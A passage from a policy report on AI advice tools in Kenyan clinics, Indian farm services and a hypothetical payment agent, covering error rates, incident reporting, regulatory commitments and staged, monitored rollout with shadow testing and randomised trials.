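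Members of the public may find it harder to use the same kind of advice. Reuters' *Oxford study shows AI no better than other methods* (2026) describes a randomised trial in which people who asked AI about medical symptoms made no better decisions than those who used other methods, such as an internet search. Because the Nigerian study rated written answers while the Oxford trial measured decisions, comparing them can't show how much the training contributed. But the two studies do suggest that a provider shouldn't assume a tool that helps nurses will also help patients.

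Most farmers rarely see a trained adviser. Pethe reports that government farm advisers reach 10% of India's farming households, and that Kenya has about one adviser for every 5,000 farmers. If a Kenyan adviser works 2,000 hours a year, each farmer gets 24 minutes a year, including the adviser's travel time. In India, farmers with large plots are 22 times as likely as those with small plots to hear from a government adviser. Shops that sell seed and chemicals fill part of the gap, but they profit from what they recommend.

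An AI tool that only advisers could use would mostly benefit the farmers they already visit. PROMPTS is a more practical compromise, because software handles routine questions and nurses handle the rest. It still depends on the software identifying urgent questions and on having enough nurses to answer them properly.

### How mistakes come to light

Penda has the clearest incident system among these services. Since 2020, any staff member has been able to file a patient safety report, even for a mistake that caused no harm, and the clinical quality team reviews every report. Korom and colleagues found 12 reports during the ten-week study, seven from the group with AI Consult and five from the group without it. The AI's advice had not created a new danger in any of these cases, but in three it had failed to suggest a safer course. One of those three involved a drug that is unsafe in early pregnancy.

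Twelve voluntary reports from nearly 40,000 visits amount to about three per 10,000. When doctors reviewed records from the earlier version, they found harmful advice in 780 per 10,000. The versions and definitions differ, and most harmful advice doesn't end up hurting anyone, but the gap is large enough to show that voluntary reports miss a great deal.

Users' complaints are an even weaker guide. Penda phoned patients eight days after their visits and reached fewer than 40% of them. Patients who had received unsuitable medicine were less likely to seek care elsewhere than those who had received only suitable medicine (7.9% compared with 12.3%), possibly because they were pleased to leave with the drugs they expected. Similarly, a farmer may never connect a failed harvest with advice from two months earlier, because harvests can fail for many reasons.

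Penda could look for harm because it had the patients' records and could contact them. The operator of an app for farmers may have only a user's phone number and question. It could still call a random sample of users after a few weeks, ask what they did and what happened, and publish the results by language.

Providers face little outside pressure to monitor their services after release. In their safety review, Agweyu and colleagues argue that such monitoring should be standard, but doubt that companies will do it unless regulators require it.

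### What public bodies and companies have undertaken

Governments have mostly acted as partners and promoters of these services. Kenya's health ministry and its Digital Health Agency approved the first Penda comparison, and the Kenyan government has endorsed PROMPTS for national expansion. Maharashtra and Kerala are building their own farm platforms with World Bank support. A government that both runs and oversees a service has a reason to report downloads more readily than errors, so an independent evaluator would be useful.

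As Bhatia and colleagues describe it, the voluntary commitment that AI developers made at India's summit in February 2026 covers testing in more languages. But it applies to the developers' models, and a company could meet it by testing only at the first of the four levels. It would not require a Telugu farm service to check whether farmers understood the advice, or a Nigerian payment company to test its agent in Yoruba.

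Outsiders can check whether a developer has kept such a promise only if it publishes the languages and tasks it tested and the scores. A public buyer, such as the state of Telangana, could ask for more when it signs an agreement for a new service. It could make each stage depend on a test by local speakers and require the provider to report serious mistakes within a fixed number of days.

### How far this supports agents that act

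For trained workers who get AI advice, the evidence favours monitored release over waiting. Penda's clinicians made fewer mistakes with the advice, and its staff found faults that earlier testing had missed. Neither study found that the advice had caused serious harm, though both were too small to rule out rare cases. For the public, early release of low-risk advice is reasonable where people have few alternatives, but the benefits of such a release remain largely unproven.

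These results don't justify letting an agent spend money. If AI Consult had been able to carry out its own recommendations, harmful ones would have taken effect in 7.8% of the reviewed consultations. Clinicians rejected some of them, which reduced the figure to 4.6%. Amina is the only comparable check on her assistant, and she has no training in spotting software errors.

An advice service can also let users act on its advice with one button press. In IANS's *AI can empower India's farmers, says World Bank chief* (2026), Ajay Banga describes a tool for women farmers in Uttar Pradesh who can't read. A farmer points her phone at a diseased leaf, and the tool names the disease and an insecticide that her cooperative sells for 25 rupees. "You press the button. It's yours," Banga said. This could save her a long trip, and 25 rupees is a small loss if the diagnosis is wrong. But she might buy the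 insecticide because of a wrong diagnosis before she can ask a neighbour, and Banga gave no figures on how often that happens.

Penda's method of release is more useful to a payment service than Penda's results. Amina's provider could run the agent in shadow mode for a few weeks. She would record her orders as usual, the agent would prepare each payment without sending it, and she would pay through her banking app. The provider would then compare the payments the agent prepared with the ones she made. Some differences would not be the agent's mistakes, such as a discount she negotiated after recording the message, so someone would have to ask her about them. She would get no benefit during this period, so the provider should pay her for her time.

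After that, the provider could give the agent, with a low spending limit, to a random half of the traders who want it and compare their losses with those of traders still paying by hand. Payments are easier to study than health because a wrong payment leaves a record straight away. Detecting a fall in wrong payments from 2% to 1% would take about 2,300 payments in each group if the payments were independent, and somewhat more in practice because one trader's payments tend to resemble each other. A service with a few hundred regular users could collect that many in a couple of months.

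MahaVISTAAR's planned help with benefit forms could show, at lower risk, how well an assistant acts on users' behalf, although a wrong account number could still delay a farmer's payment for months. The state could start in some districts and compare them with the others on how many forms officials reject, how many payments reach the right person, and how long farmers wait.
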